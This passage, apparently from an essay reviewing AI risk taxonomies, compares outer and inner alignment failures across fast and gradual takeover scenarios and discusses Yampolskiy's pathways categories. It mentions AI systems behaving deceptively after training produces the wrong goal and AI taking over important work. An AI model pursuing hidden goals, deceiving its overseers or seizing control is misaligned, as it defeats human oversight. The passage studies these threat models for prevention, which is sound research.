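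They combine these two failures with two speeds of progress. Either one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, or many AIs gradually take over important work. The matrix mostly can't show how the four resulting scenarios differ. A badly chosen reward and a training process that accidentally produces the wrong goal are both mistakes made before deployment, so both belong in cell c. The deceptive behaviour that follows could also go in cell h, but that cell doesn't distinguish between the two causes either.

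The distinction between outer and inner failures matters for training a safe system. Better rewards might correct an outer failure but not an inner one, because the system would still be pursuing something other than the reward. Burden and colleagues doubt that the distinction would make much practical difference to how a superintelligence took over. Its value is in prevention, which was also Yampolskiy's reason for studying pathways. His categories were too broad for researchers working on training methods, which may be one reason they developed their own.
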